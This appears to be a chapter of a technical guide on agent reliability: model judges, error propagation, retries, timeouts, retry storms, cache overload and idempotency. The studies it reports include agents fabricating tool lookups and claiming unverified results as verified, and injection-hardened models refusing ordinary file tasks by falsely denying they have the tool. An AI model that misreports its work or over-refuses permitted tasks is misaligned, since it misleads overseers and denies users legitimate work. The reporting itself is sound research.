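A model judge is the easiest broad check to add, since it needs only a prompt. Measurements of its accuracy vary widely. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by agents operating phones. On four of the paper's benchmarks, the best judge was correct on 88% to 95% of runs. Some judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence from earlier steps, so they rejected successful runs.

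Judges did much worse in Advani's tests, which measured how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could separate false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any of five prompts, and giving judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

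A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judge models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

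A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs, depending on the type. It flagged the clean runs equally often because the text it saw was identical, so its flags did not detect the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

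Advani also tried a step-by-step prompt, but it helped little. One likely reason for the difference is that Mohammadi's runs followed a script, so a single inserted fault stood out, while Advani's failures were errors that real models made on their own.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The check in the invoice example judges 935 of 1,000 amounts correctly, or 93.5%, but a judge that approved everything would still be right about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often the judge accepts the agent's actual errors. If the two models share blind spots, this may happen far more often than the judge's accuracy suggests.

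### Where errors enter a long run

An agent may work for hundreds of steps before it produces anything to check. Wang and colleagues studied where errors begin in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. Claude read each run in full and followed a written procedure to record where the first consequential error occurred and what happened to it.

In the question-answering runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median delay before an error showed in the outcome was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were poor decisions despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming a lookup that never took place. A final acceptance test could stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but only after the agent had wasted most of its work.

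In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief.

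Claude also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goal and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
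| Executable tests | 21% |

These percentages are upper limits on what the controls would achieve, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of the controls in place. A judge may be given the relevant evidence and still approve the run, as Advani's judges often did. Human annotators did not repeat the analysis, but in 59% of the runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the error within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. The sample also excludes runs in which agents noticed a mistake and recovered, so the 88% figure overstates how often agents in general ignore contrary evidence.

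### Is a good checker as hard to build as a good agent?

A checker that could recognise every wrong answer would seem to need all the knowledge needed to produce the right one, so the firm could use such a checker to do the billing itself. Melliar-Smith partly accepts this, calling it optimistic to expect a test to need only 10% of the resources of the main calculation and suggesting that the two will often need about the same.

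Some results are nevertheless much easier to check than to produce. Finding a timetable without clashes may take a long search, but checking one for clashes takes a single pass through the list. Software can check a formal proof line by line, however hard it was to find. Checking is also easy when an independent record exists. The billing firm can compare $400 with the balance in its accounts without reading the invoice.

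Checking a result can take longer than producing it when the requirement covers a whole body of data. In Melliar-Smith's example, adding one item to a large ordered structure is quick, but confirming that the entire structure is still in order is slow. A faster alternative is to check that the operation made the required change and no other. The billing harness could likewise confirm that a run created one charge and altered no other customer's record, without auditing every account.

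Checking an answer is little easier than producing it when the answer claims to be complete. If an agent lists every contract with a penalty clause, a checker can quickly confirm that each listed contract has one, but confirming that none is missing requires another full search. Checking is also no easier when the answer depends on judgement, such as whether a complaint deserves a refund, and no record contains the right answer.

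Mathematical arguments written in ordinary prose fall in between. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reject invalid solutions while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. It used weaker models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. On a set of competition problems, repeated votes by one model rejected 38% of invalid solutions, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping.

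Nie and colleagues then had one set of model calls propose specific errors and another check whether each error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This raised the rejection rate to 70%, and training the checker raised it to 90%. On research-level problems, the rate rose from 36% with voting to 62% with the trained checker. If one candidate proof in ten were valid, an expert using the trained checker would still have to read between four and five candidates for each valid one, compared with about seven with voting.

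## Retries: when another attempt helps

When a call gets no reply, or an acceptance test rejects an output, the simplest response is to try again. A retry is any repetition of an operation after a failed attempt, and engineers use the word for three different acts.

Resending means sending the same request again because the request or its reply got lost. If the connection drops while the harness is fetching invoice 1047, the harness repeats the fetch. Resampling means drawing a new sample from the model with the same prompt. Reprompting means asking again after adding the rejected answer and an error message such as "The amount does not match the balance owed" to the prompt. Each method changes something different between attempts, and a retry can help only if that change affects the cause of the failure.

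| Act | What changes | It can help if | It won't help if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending | The state of the network or service | The connection dropped for a moment | The customer's card has expired |
| Resampling | The random choice of tokens | "400" had a probability of 2% | A smudge makes "400" the most probable reading |
| Reprompting | The prompt | The message contains something the model lacked | The message says only that the answer is wrong |

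Resending a charge can bill the customer twice if the first charge went through but its confirmation got lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore recommends checking the outside system before retrying any action whose outcome is unclear.

### Transient and recurring faults

Gray conjectured in 1985 that most faults in mature software disappear when the program restarts and repeats the operation. He called these faults Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they go away when a programmer looks for them. Faults that recur every time are Bohrbugs, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom.

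Gray checked this using error logs from the spooler, the software that queues jobs for printers, on several dozen Tandem systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a duplicate process repeated the operation. The duplicate also failed in only one of 132 cases. Gray's explanation was that testing and months of use remove the bugs that fail every time. The remaining bugs depend on rare coincidences, such as two programs changing the same record at once, which have usually passed a second later.

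The figure covers only faults that the spooler detected, in software that had been in use for a long time. Other programs can have the opposite pattern. For example, most bug reports for the Apache web server describe faults that recur on the same input.

Gray's reasoning also depends on the operation having succeeded before ("After all, it worked a minute ago!"). The billing agent has never processed invoice 1047, so it has no earlier success to suggest that the model can read it. A model's fault can also fall between transient and recurring. The same model may misread one invoice 2% of the time and another 90% of the time.

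### Why the failure rate does not simply multiply

The usual case for retrying is a short argument:

1. Each attempt fails with probability p.
2. Attempts are independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely.
3. Therefore n attempts all fail with probability pⁿ.

If an agent fails 22% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail with probability 0.22³, or about 1.1%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, instead give each task its own probability of success and treat attempts as independent only once the task is fixed. Under their model, raising the average failure rate across many tasks to the power n gives the wrong probability that n attempts will all fail.

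Suppose the firm has 1,000 invoices. On 800 legible ones, each attempt fails 5% of the time. On 200 smudged ones, each attempt fails 90% of the time. The average failure rate is 22%. Assume that the harness detects every failure, and that repeated attempts at any one invoice are independent. The number of invoices still unsolved is then:

| Attempts | Legible | Smudged | Total | Predicted from the 22% average |
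|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 180 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 2 | 162 | 164 | 48 |
| 3 | 0 | 146 | 146 | 11 |

After three attempts, 14.6% of invoices are still unsolved, compared with the 1.1% expected if every attempt failed 22% of the time. The first attempt solves nearly all the legible invoices, so 180 of the 220 that go to a second attempt are smudged, and that attempt fails on 75% of the 220. Reducing the unsolved share to 1.1% would take 28 attempts.

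For two attempts the discrepancy has an exact form. If p̄ is the average failure rate and Var(p) is the variance of the rate across tasks, then

P(both attempts fail) = p̄² + Var(p).

Here that is 0.048 + 0.116 = 0.164. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes retries less effective than you would expect from the average, even with perfect detection.

### How much repeated runs vary

To predict how much retries will help, a firm needs to run each task several times and see how failures are spread across tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting a success rate from a single run.

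Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, analysed repeated runs from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Nearly every task had five runs per model. Their counts make it possible to compare the pⁿ prediction with what happened:

| Model | Failed in one run | Predicted to fail all five | Failed all five |
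|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35% | 0.5% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 1.6% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 2.7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 18% | 45% |

Opus 5.5 passed 34 tasks every time, failed 14 every time and had mixed results on 18. It passed 47 in the run used for its recorded score. A harness that could recognise success and make up to four more attempts would have raised this to 52, whereas the formula predicts nearly all 66. Some of the 14 tasks it always failed may still be solvable, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

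Retries look more promising in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so on most tasks another attempt had a real chance of working. It still failed about 54 tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had the same independent 51.7% chance of success, we would expect it to fail no task all 20 times.

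Two features of the experiment make retries look more effective than they would be in practice. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, so a harness would have needed a good acceptance test to detect the failures and retry. Li and colleagues also restored the simulated company's records before each attempt, while a retry in production starts from whatever state the failed attempt left.

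Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success on a single attempt rose from about 52% to 61%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Retries help on those tasks, so a firm that switches to the trained model should expect less benefit from retrying.

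### Failed attempts that stay in the prompt

Reprompting leaves the failed attempt where the model will read it again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that this "contaminates" later attempts. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

Yang applied this to a coding agent from the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula gives 81.2% when p₁ is 11.3%, but Yang chose that value to fit the result, so the match isn't evidence of contamination. Differences in difficulty between problems explain the result equally well. An agent that could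 never solve 18.8% of the problems and failed 6.3% of its attempts at the others would produce the same two percentages without contamination.

Retries also fall short of the prediction when each attempt starts afresh. Another coding agent, USEagent, solved 33.2% of problems on one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty.

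Yang advises always clearing the context before a retry. This is plausible when the failed attempt contains a long chain of wrong reasoning, but it also discards the error message, which may be the only useful thing the attempt produced. The harness can instead start with a clean prompt and add only the error message.

### Refusals that repeat

A harness that keeps retrying a recurring fault can use up an agent's steps, as Li and Zhao (2026) show in *The Autonomy Tax*. They studied models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The agents had 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and a limit of ten steps. One training method, SecAlign, made two models refuse the first step of nearly half the tasks, before they had read any outside text. Asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one agent replied that it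 could not access files, although it had a tool for listing them. The harness treated the refusal as a recoverable error and kept retrying, but the agent repeated the refusal until it ran out of steps.

| Model | Training | Refused first step | Ran out of steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1.0% | 13.4% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 0.0% | 49.5% | 6.1 |
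| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% | 9.9 |

These are small, old models, and the researchers always took the most probable token instead of sampling, so only the growing record of earlier steps changed between attempts. Li and Zhao describe the loops as unrecoverable, but Llama refused the first step of 46 tasks and ran out of steps on 35, so at least 11 tasks that began with a refusal still finished. Mistral ran out of steps on far more tasks than it began with a refusal, so other faults must have contributed.

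### Classify the failure before retrying

The harness should therefore identify the kind of failure before it chooses a response. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* likewise recommends retries for transient errors, fallbacks for persistent ones, and human attention only for failures that the system cannot recover from. It warns against retrying every failure in the same way, because this delays getting help from someone who could fix the problem. It also recommends limiting the number of retries and using growing, randomised waits between them to avoid overloading a struggling service.

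The guidance is easiest to apply to conventional errors, which often come with a code that identifies the problem. A rejected $400 charge has no code showing whether the model drew an unlucky sample or cannot read the scan, but the harness can use the outcomes of earlier attempts as evidence of which it was. In the invoice example, 82% of the invoices that fail once are smudged, as are 99% of those that fail twice. A second attempt is worth making because it succeeds on 56 of the 220 failures. A third succeeds on only 18 of the remaining 164, so after two failures the harness should change something other than the random draw. AWS lists several such changes, including refining the prompt, substituting another tool and rebuilding the context.

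For the billing agent, the rule might look like this:

| What the harness observes | Probable fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The document store does not reply | Transient | Wait, then resend |
| No receipt arrives for a charge | Unknown | Find out whether the charge went through |
| The payment service reports an expired card | Recurring | Ask the customer for another card |
| The model's reply has no amount field | Either | Reprompt with the error message |
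| The amount fails the acceptance test once | Either | Resample once |
| The amount fails again | Recurring | Try another model or a better scan, or ask a clerk |
| The model refuses the task | Probably recurring | Try another model or ask a clerk |

Automatic retries may not be justified even when a fault is correctly identified as transient. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a test on 102 programming tasks in which a tool failed once or twice and then recovered. When the fault was in Git, the agent completed 53 tasks without automatic retries and 52 with them. When it was in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs its code, the agent completed 49 without and 46 with. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results could not rule out a gain of about 11 percentage points from automatic retries. One possible explanation is that a coding agent sees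 the error message and can run the command again itself, so the harness adds little by retrying first.

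## Timeouts, backoff and retry storms

Before a harness can retry an unanswered call, it has to decide that no reply is coming. It does this with a timeout, the longest time it will wait for a request to complete. Suppose the payment service has been silent for 30 seconds. It may have crashed, the network may have lost its reply, or it may be about to answer after working through a long queue. The harness cannot tell these cases apart, because in each it has received nothing. Unless a healthy service always replies within a known time, a timeout is only a guess that the service has failed.

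A timeout that is too short repeats work that was about to finish, and if the request was a charge, the payment service may already have made it. A timeout that is too long ties up memory and connections. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time, with about 100 normally busy. If 5% of requests stop completing and the timeout is 100 seconds, the stuck requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so the service runs out and about 80% of all requests fail.

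Engineers usually choose a timeout by deciding what share of healthy requests they are willing to abandon. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, suggests a rate such as 0.1%, which means setting the timeout at the duration within which 99.9% of past requests finished. According to the article, this works well in most cases, but the timeout needs some padding when nearly all requests take about the same time, because a small slowdown could otherwise make many of them time out. Model calls pose the opposite problem, since healthy ones vary widely in duration.

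### Why model calls are hard to time

A model call has three parts. It waits in a queue, the model reads the prompt (a stage called prefill), and then the model writes the reply one token at a time (decode). A healthy call therefore takes roughly

queueing time + prefill time + (number of output tokens × time per token).

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured a small model on a lightly loaded GPU. The first token arrived after a median of 0.31 seconds and the last after 4.5 seconds. The median reply had 300 tokens, so each token took about 14 milliseconds. At that speed, a reply of 20,000 tokens would take nearly five minutes. A reasoning model may write that much reasoning before a one-line answer, and the length is not known in advance.

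Suppose 99% of the billing agent's model calls finish within 5 seconds, and the other 1%, about disputed invoices, take up to five minutes. To abandon only 0.1% of healthy calls, the harness needs a timeout close to five minutes, so it would take that long to detect that a call that normally takes five seconds had failed. A ten-second timeout would cut off the calls about disputed invoices every time, because each retry takes as long as the original. The firm can narrow the range of durations each timeout must cover by setting separate timeouts for routine and disputed invoices.

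Streaming, in which the provider sends each token as soon as the model produces it, gives the harness more to go on. It can then set three different limits:

| Limit on | What it catches | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The wait for the first token | A dead service or a very long queue | It can cut off a healthy call with a long prompt, or one whose reasoning the provider does not stream |
| The gap between tokens | A connection that dies partway through a reply | It misses a model that repeats itself endlessly, because tokens keep arriving |
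| The whole call | A reply that goes on too long | It can cut off a long reply that is progressing normally |

Zhang and Wang point out that the default 600-second timeout in OpenAI's Python library limits each wait for the next byte, so a reply that keeps streaming never triggers it. The setting is easy to mistake for a ten-minute limit on the whole call.

The time limit on the whole call should come from the job it belongs to. Google recommends deadline propagation, in which every request inherits the time left from the request that caused it. If the clerk needs the invoice processed within 60 seconds and the first three steps took 40, the payment call gets 20 seconds, or slightly less to allow for network delay.

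### Backoff, jitter and retry budgets

When a call times out and another attempt could succeed, the harness has to choose when to retry. An immediate retry adds load to a service that may be slow because it is already overloaded. Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success.

Exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failure, usually by doubling it up to a maximum. Jitter adds a random element. Without it, a thousand harnesses that lost their connections in the same second would all return together one second later, and again two seconds after that. In a common version, the harness picks each wait at random between zero and a limit that doubles. If the limit starts at 1 second and stops growing at 10, two harnesses that failed together might wait as follows:

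| After failed attempt | Longest possible wait | Harness A waits | Harness B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 3.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 2.6 s | 7.5 s |
| 5 | 10 s | 9.0 s | 4.3 s |

Backoff spreads retries out but does not reduce how many each call can make. If the harness makes four attempts per call and every attempt fails, the service eventually receives four times its normal traffic as new calls keep arriving.

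A retry budget limits a client's total retries across all its requests. Google's *Handling Overload* describes combining this budget with a limit on each request. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a data centre is rejecting most of its traffic, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow almost threefold. Adding the 10% budget keeps traffic to about 1.1 times its original level. When failures are rare, clients never reach the budget, so it doesn't restrict them. Amazon uses a similar scheme, in which clients retry freely until they use up a stock of permits, called tokens, and then retry only at a fixed rate.

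### How retries multiply

Retries in one layer of a system multiply the retries in the layer above. Google describes a database behind three layers of software, each of which makes up to four attempts. One user click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database while it is already failing from overload. The Amazon Builders' Library gives a figure of 243 for five layers with three attempts each.

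Agents can accumulate unplanned layers of retries. OpenAI's Python library retries a timed-out call twice by default. The harness may put its own retry loop around the library, and a scheduler may restart any run that fails. Tool calls can have another layer that ordinary software lacks, because the model receives the error message and may issue the same call again. If the model, the harness and the payment company's library each make four attempts, the payment service may receive 64 requests for one charge.

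Both companies recommend retrying in a single layer. Google prefers the layer directly above the service that rejected the request. Retrying there also wastes the least work. If the mail service fails at step 6 of the invoice run, resending the email takes one call, while restarting the run repeats the first five steps. When the service is too busy for any retry to help, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", and each layer passes the failure upward without retrying.

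### Metastable failure

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for such failures. They occur in vulnerable systems, which handle their usual load but lack the spare capacity to recover from every temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has passed.

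*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. One outage at IBM lasted over three days. Operators often had to throttle or drop requests to recover, because removing the trigger was not enough.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates this loop with a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients time out after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. For 200 seconds the load rises to 20 requests per second, and the queue grows to about 100. A new request then waits around 10 seconds, so its client times out and sends another copy before the server reaches the first. The server spends its time on requests that nobody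 is waiting for, and the copies keep the queue full. Ten minutes after the load returns to 9.5, the queue has still not emptied.

### Why cancelling abandoned calls is not enough

One remedy for a retry storm is to stop working on requests whose clients are no longer waiting, and Google advises engineers to pass every cancellation to all the services involved. Zhang and Wang tested whether this ends a retry storm in vLLM, an engine that runs language models on GPUs and queues the calls to them.

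The engine's measured capacity was about 2.8 calls per second with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test sent calls at 0.6 times that rate, then at 2.7 times for 107 seconds, then at 0.6 times again for twelve minutes. The client gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, waiting a random time of up to 3 seconds before each retry. A call counted as delivered if the client received the complete reply within 14 minutes, on any attempt.

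The surge exceeded capacity by 1.7 for 107 seconds, which left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work. Afterwards the engine had 0.4 of its capacity to spare, so clearing the backlog would take about 455 seconds. Some calls would therefore time out even without retries. The engine delivered these shares of the calls that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge:

| | Cancellation off | Cancellation on |
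|---|---|---|
| Retries off | 72–75% | 89–91% |
| Retries on | 0% | 13–15% |

Two other models showed the same pattern. With both retries and cancellation on, the engine delivered 12% to 38% of the later calls across all three models and did not recover within the twelve minutes.

With cancellation off, the system collapsed because four attempts per call raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. The engine kept finishing work at more than 95% of its capacity, but each client had stopped waiting by the time its reply was ready.

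Cancellation removes that waste but creates another kind. Attempts still arrive at 2.4 times capacity, so the queue grows until the attempts at the front have waited nearly 120 seconds. The engine serves the oldest attempt first, which is the one about to time out. In Zhang and Wang's traces, the typical retry that reached the GPU did so less than half a second before its deadline. The engine began processing a 12,000-token prompt, the client timed out, the engine dropped the work, and a new retry joined the back of the queue. Attempts that the engine later dropped accounted for 79% to 85% of the prompt tokens it processed.

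This explanation fits what happened when the researchers changed the surge or the order in which calls were served. After a surge of only 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries. That surge leaves a backlog of about 54 seconds, so calls still reach the GPU well before their deadline. With cancellation on and a limit of 100 calls in the engine at once, serving the newest call first restored service, but serving the oldest first did not.

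Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the order of service matters. In their model of a retry storm, either serving original requests before retries or using exponential backoff can eliminate the failure. Limiting the number of retries does not, although AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a limit on retries or elapsed time for this purpose. Zhang and Wang's client was limited to four attempts, and the engine still collapsed. Their experiment does not show whether backoff would have prevented this, because a 3-second wait is short compared with a 120-second timeout.

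### Refusing retries or attaching them

Zhang and Wang then looked for ways to stop retries from adding work to the engine's queue. They placed a proxy, a program that relays calls, between the client and the engine. In some runs the proxy enforced a retry budget, refusing retries beyond 10% of first attempts and telling the client how long to wait. In others it attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call, so that the client received the original reply when it was ready. With cancellation off, the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

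| Control | Surge calls delivered | Later calls delivered within 120 s | Later calls delivered at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | 0% | 0% |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% | 82–85% |
| Attaching retries | 100% | 83–90% | 100% |

"Later calls" here are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge.

The budget refused more than nine in ten retries, which let the queue drain. But when the proxy refused a client's retries, the client might get no reply, even though the engine went on to finish its original attempt. Attaching a retry to the original attempt lets the client receive that reply. The client also keeps its original place in the queue, so the backlog drains as it would without retries.

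Cancelling a request's work leaves its retry with nothing to attach to. When the proxy cancelled work as soon as a client disconnected, the retry arrived a moment too late, and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this, because the client always retried sooner than that.

With cancellation on, a firm has to choose between replying promptly and replying to every call. The budget delivered 99% of calls made after the surge within 120 seconds, compared with 89% for attaching with delayed cancellation. However, it delivered only about half the calls from the surge itself, while attaching delivered them all. A late reply is still useful to a billing agent, which cannot continue without it, but someone using a chatbot may have closed the window by then.

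The experiments used synthetic prompts on one version of vLLM, and calls arrived on schedule even when the engine slowed down. Real agents usually wait for one reply before sending the next call, so each agent sends fewer calls when the engine is slow. This should reduce the load on the engine, but each agent also takes longer to finish.

### A collapse that needs no retries

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these longer sessions can sustain an overload by themselves. A session is one complete agent run. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step, the engine has already processed most of the prompt. Engines therefore cache the results and process only the new text. In the coding-agent runs that Lu and colleagues used, the median prompt had about 25,600 tokens, and 98% of prompt tokens had appeared in the preceding call.

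They replayed these runs on an engine called SGLang, using one GPU to read prompts and another to write replies. New sessions arrived at 3.3 per minute, which used only a twelfth of the engine's capacity for reading prompts. Then the arrival rate doubled for ten minutes and returned to normal.

Lu and colleagues counted a session as useful if it took no more than four times as long as it would on an idle engine and the engine wrote nearly all its tokens fast enough. Sessions that started in the hour after the surge produced 17 useful completions per hour, compared with 138 without the surge. The median wait for a first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. The engine still completed 80% as many calls as it would have without the surge, so a count of finished calls would have badly understated the damage.

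The loop runs as follows:

1. The surge adds sessions, and their conversations no longer all fit in the cache.
2. The engine discards the conversations it used least recently, including those of agents that are waiting for a tool.
3. When such an agent returns, the engine has to read its conversation again from the start, which slows every call in the queue.
4. Slower calls keep sessions open longer, while new sessions continue to arrive.
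5. More open sessions compete for the cache, and the engine discards more conversations.

The fourth step follows from Little's law, by which the average number of open sessions equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average session length. At 3.3 arrivals per minute, sessions that last 13 minutes keep about 43 open at a time. If slow calls stretch them to 26 minutes, about 86 will be open at the same arrival rate. In the experiment, the share of prompt tokens found in the engine's cache fell from 95% to 27%. The work of reading uncached text rose more than tenfold, to about the GPU's limit.

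A further test supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues sent a burst of short sessions in two matching runs. In one, they terminated all the burst sessions when the burst ended, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes, and ordinary sessions continued to pile up even after the last burst session had finished.

Escaping this state can require cutting traffic much further than avoiding it would. Lu and colleagues simulated a larger deployment running at half its normal overload threshold. After a severe surge, it recovered when they cut arrivals to 10% of that threshold, but not when they cut them to 20%. A bigger cache lets the engine handle heavier loads, but a large enough surge can still trap it in this state if the cache is still the first resource to run short.

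Lu and colleagues therefore built a controller that limits the number of active sessions, gives earlier arrivals priority, stores conversations in spare memory and rejects excess work. In four surge tests on real GPUs, it produced 2.35 to 3.59 times as many useful sessions as a standard engine with an extended cache. All the hardware tests used one model, and the evidence for other configurations comes from simulation.

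### What the harness and the provider should each do

The billing firm controls its harness but usually not the engine. It should switch off retries in every layer but one and share one retry budget among all its agents. When an overloaded provider specifies how long to wait, the harness should wait that long. It should also allow plenty of time for the first token. A harness that gives up usually loses its place in the queue, and in Zhang and Wang's tests the collapse began only when the backlog approached or exceeded the client's timeout. With a 600-second timeout, the same loop would need a backlog of about ten minutes to start. A long timeout also makes the harness slower to detect a dead service. Once tokens start to arrive, a much shorter limit on the gaps between them can catch a broken connection.

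During a slowdown, the harness should finish the invoices it has begun before starting new ones, since every extra run may compete for the provider's cache. It should also send the same identifier with every attempt at a call, so that a provider that supports attaching can recognise them. OpenAI's library did not do this by default when Zhang and Wang tested it, but if the caller added an identifier, the library sent it again when retrying.

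A provider should refuse excess work before it reaches the engine's queue, and it should limit whole sessions as well as single calls, because an agent waiting for a tool has no call in progress but its conversation still needs space in the cache. The provider also needs to measure all the work its engine does. vLLM's counter of prompt tokens records a prompt only when the first output token appears, so in the traced runs with cancellation enabled, it missed between a third and a half of the prompt tokens the engine processed. Software that adds GPUs based on that counter would underestimate the load.

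If every call needs an answer, the provider should attach each retry to the work already in progress and delay cancelling that work for slightly longer than clients usually wait before retrying. Large services run many proxies, and a retry may reach a proxy that has no record of the original call, so the provider has to either send all attempts at a call to the same proxy or let the proxies share their records.

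## Idempotency: acting once when the outcome is unknown

When the $480 charge for invoice 1047 times out, the harness does not know whether the network lost the request or the reply, or whether the payment service is still processing the charge. Helland (2012) points out in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* that only a response can settle this. The harness needs to resend the request if the network lost it, but otherwise resending may charge the customer twice.

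The harness could provide a weaker guarantee. If it never resends the charge, the charge happens at most once, but the firm may not get paid. If it resends until a receipt arrives, the charge happens at least once, but the customer may pay twice. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as relatively simple to achieve and an exactly-once guarantee as more difficult.

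Exactly-once means that a request has one effect, even if the sender gets no reply and has to send it again. Brooker (2014) knew of no general way to achieve this for every kind of side effect and suspected that none exists, but considered idempotence the simplest of the solutions that work well in practice.

### Idempotent operations

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. In Helland's examples, sweeping a floor is idempotent and withdrawing $1 billion is not. The withdrawal becomes idempotent if it is labelled "withdrawal XYZ" and the bank processes it only if it has not already done so, because the label lets the bank recognise a repeat. Extra log entries and wasted computing time don't count as different effects.

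Idempotency is different from determinism. A deterministic operation always gives the same output for the same input. Subtracting $480 from a balance is deterministic but not idempotent, since doing it twice subtracts $960. A model call that reads an invoice is the opposite, since its answer may change from one call to the next but repeating it has no effect on the customer. The harness can therefore repeat the call safely, but it may get back a request for a different charge.

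### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key turns an ordinary charge into something like withdrawal XYZ. In the scheme that the payments company Stripe describes in *Idempotent requests*, the client generates a unique key and sends it with the charge. The service saves the result under that key. If the harness hears nothing, it sends the same request with the same key, and it doesn't need to know what happened to the first one:

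| What happened to the first request | What the service does with the retry |
|---|---|
| The network lost it | Makes the charge |
| The charge went through but the network lost the reply | Returns the saved receipt |
| The service is still working on it | Reports a conflict, and the harness waits and resends |

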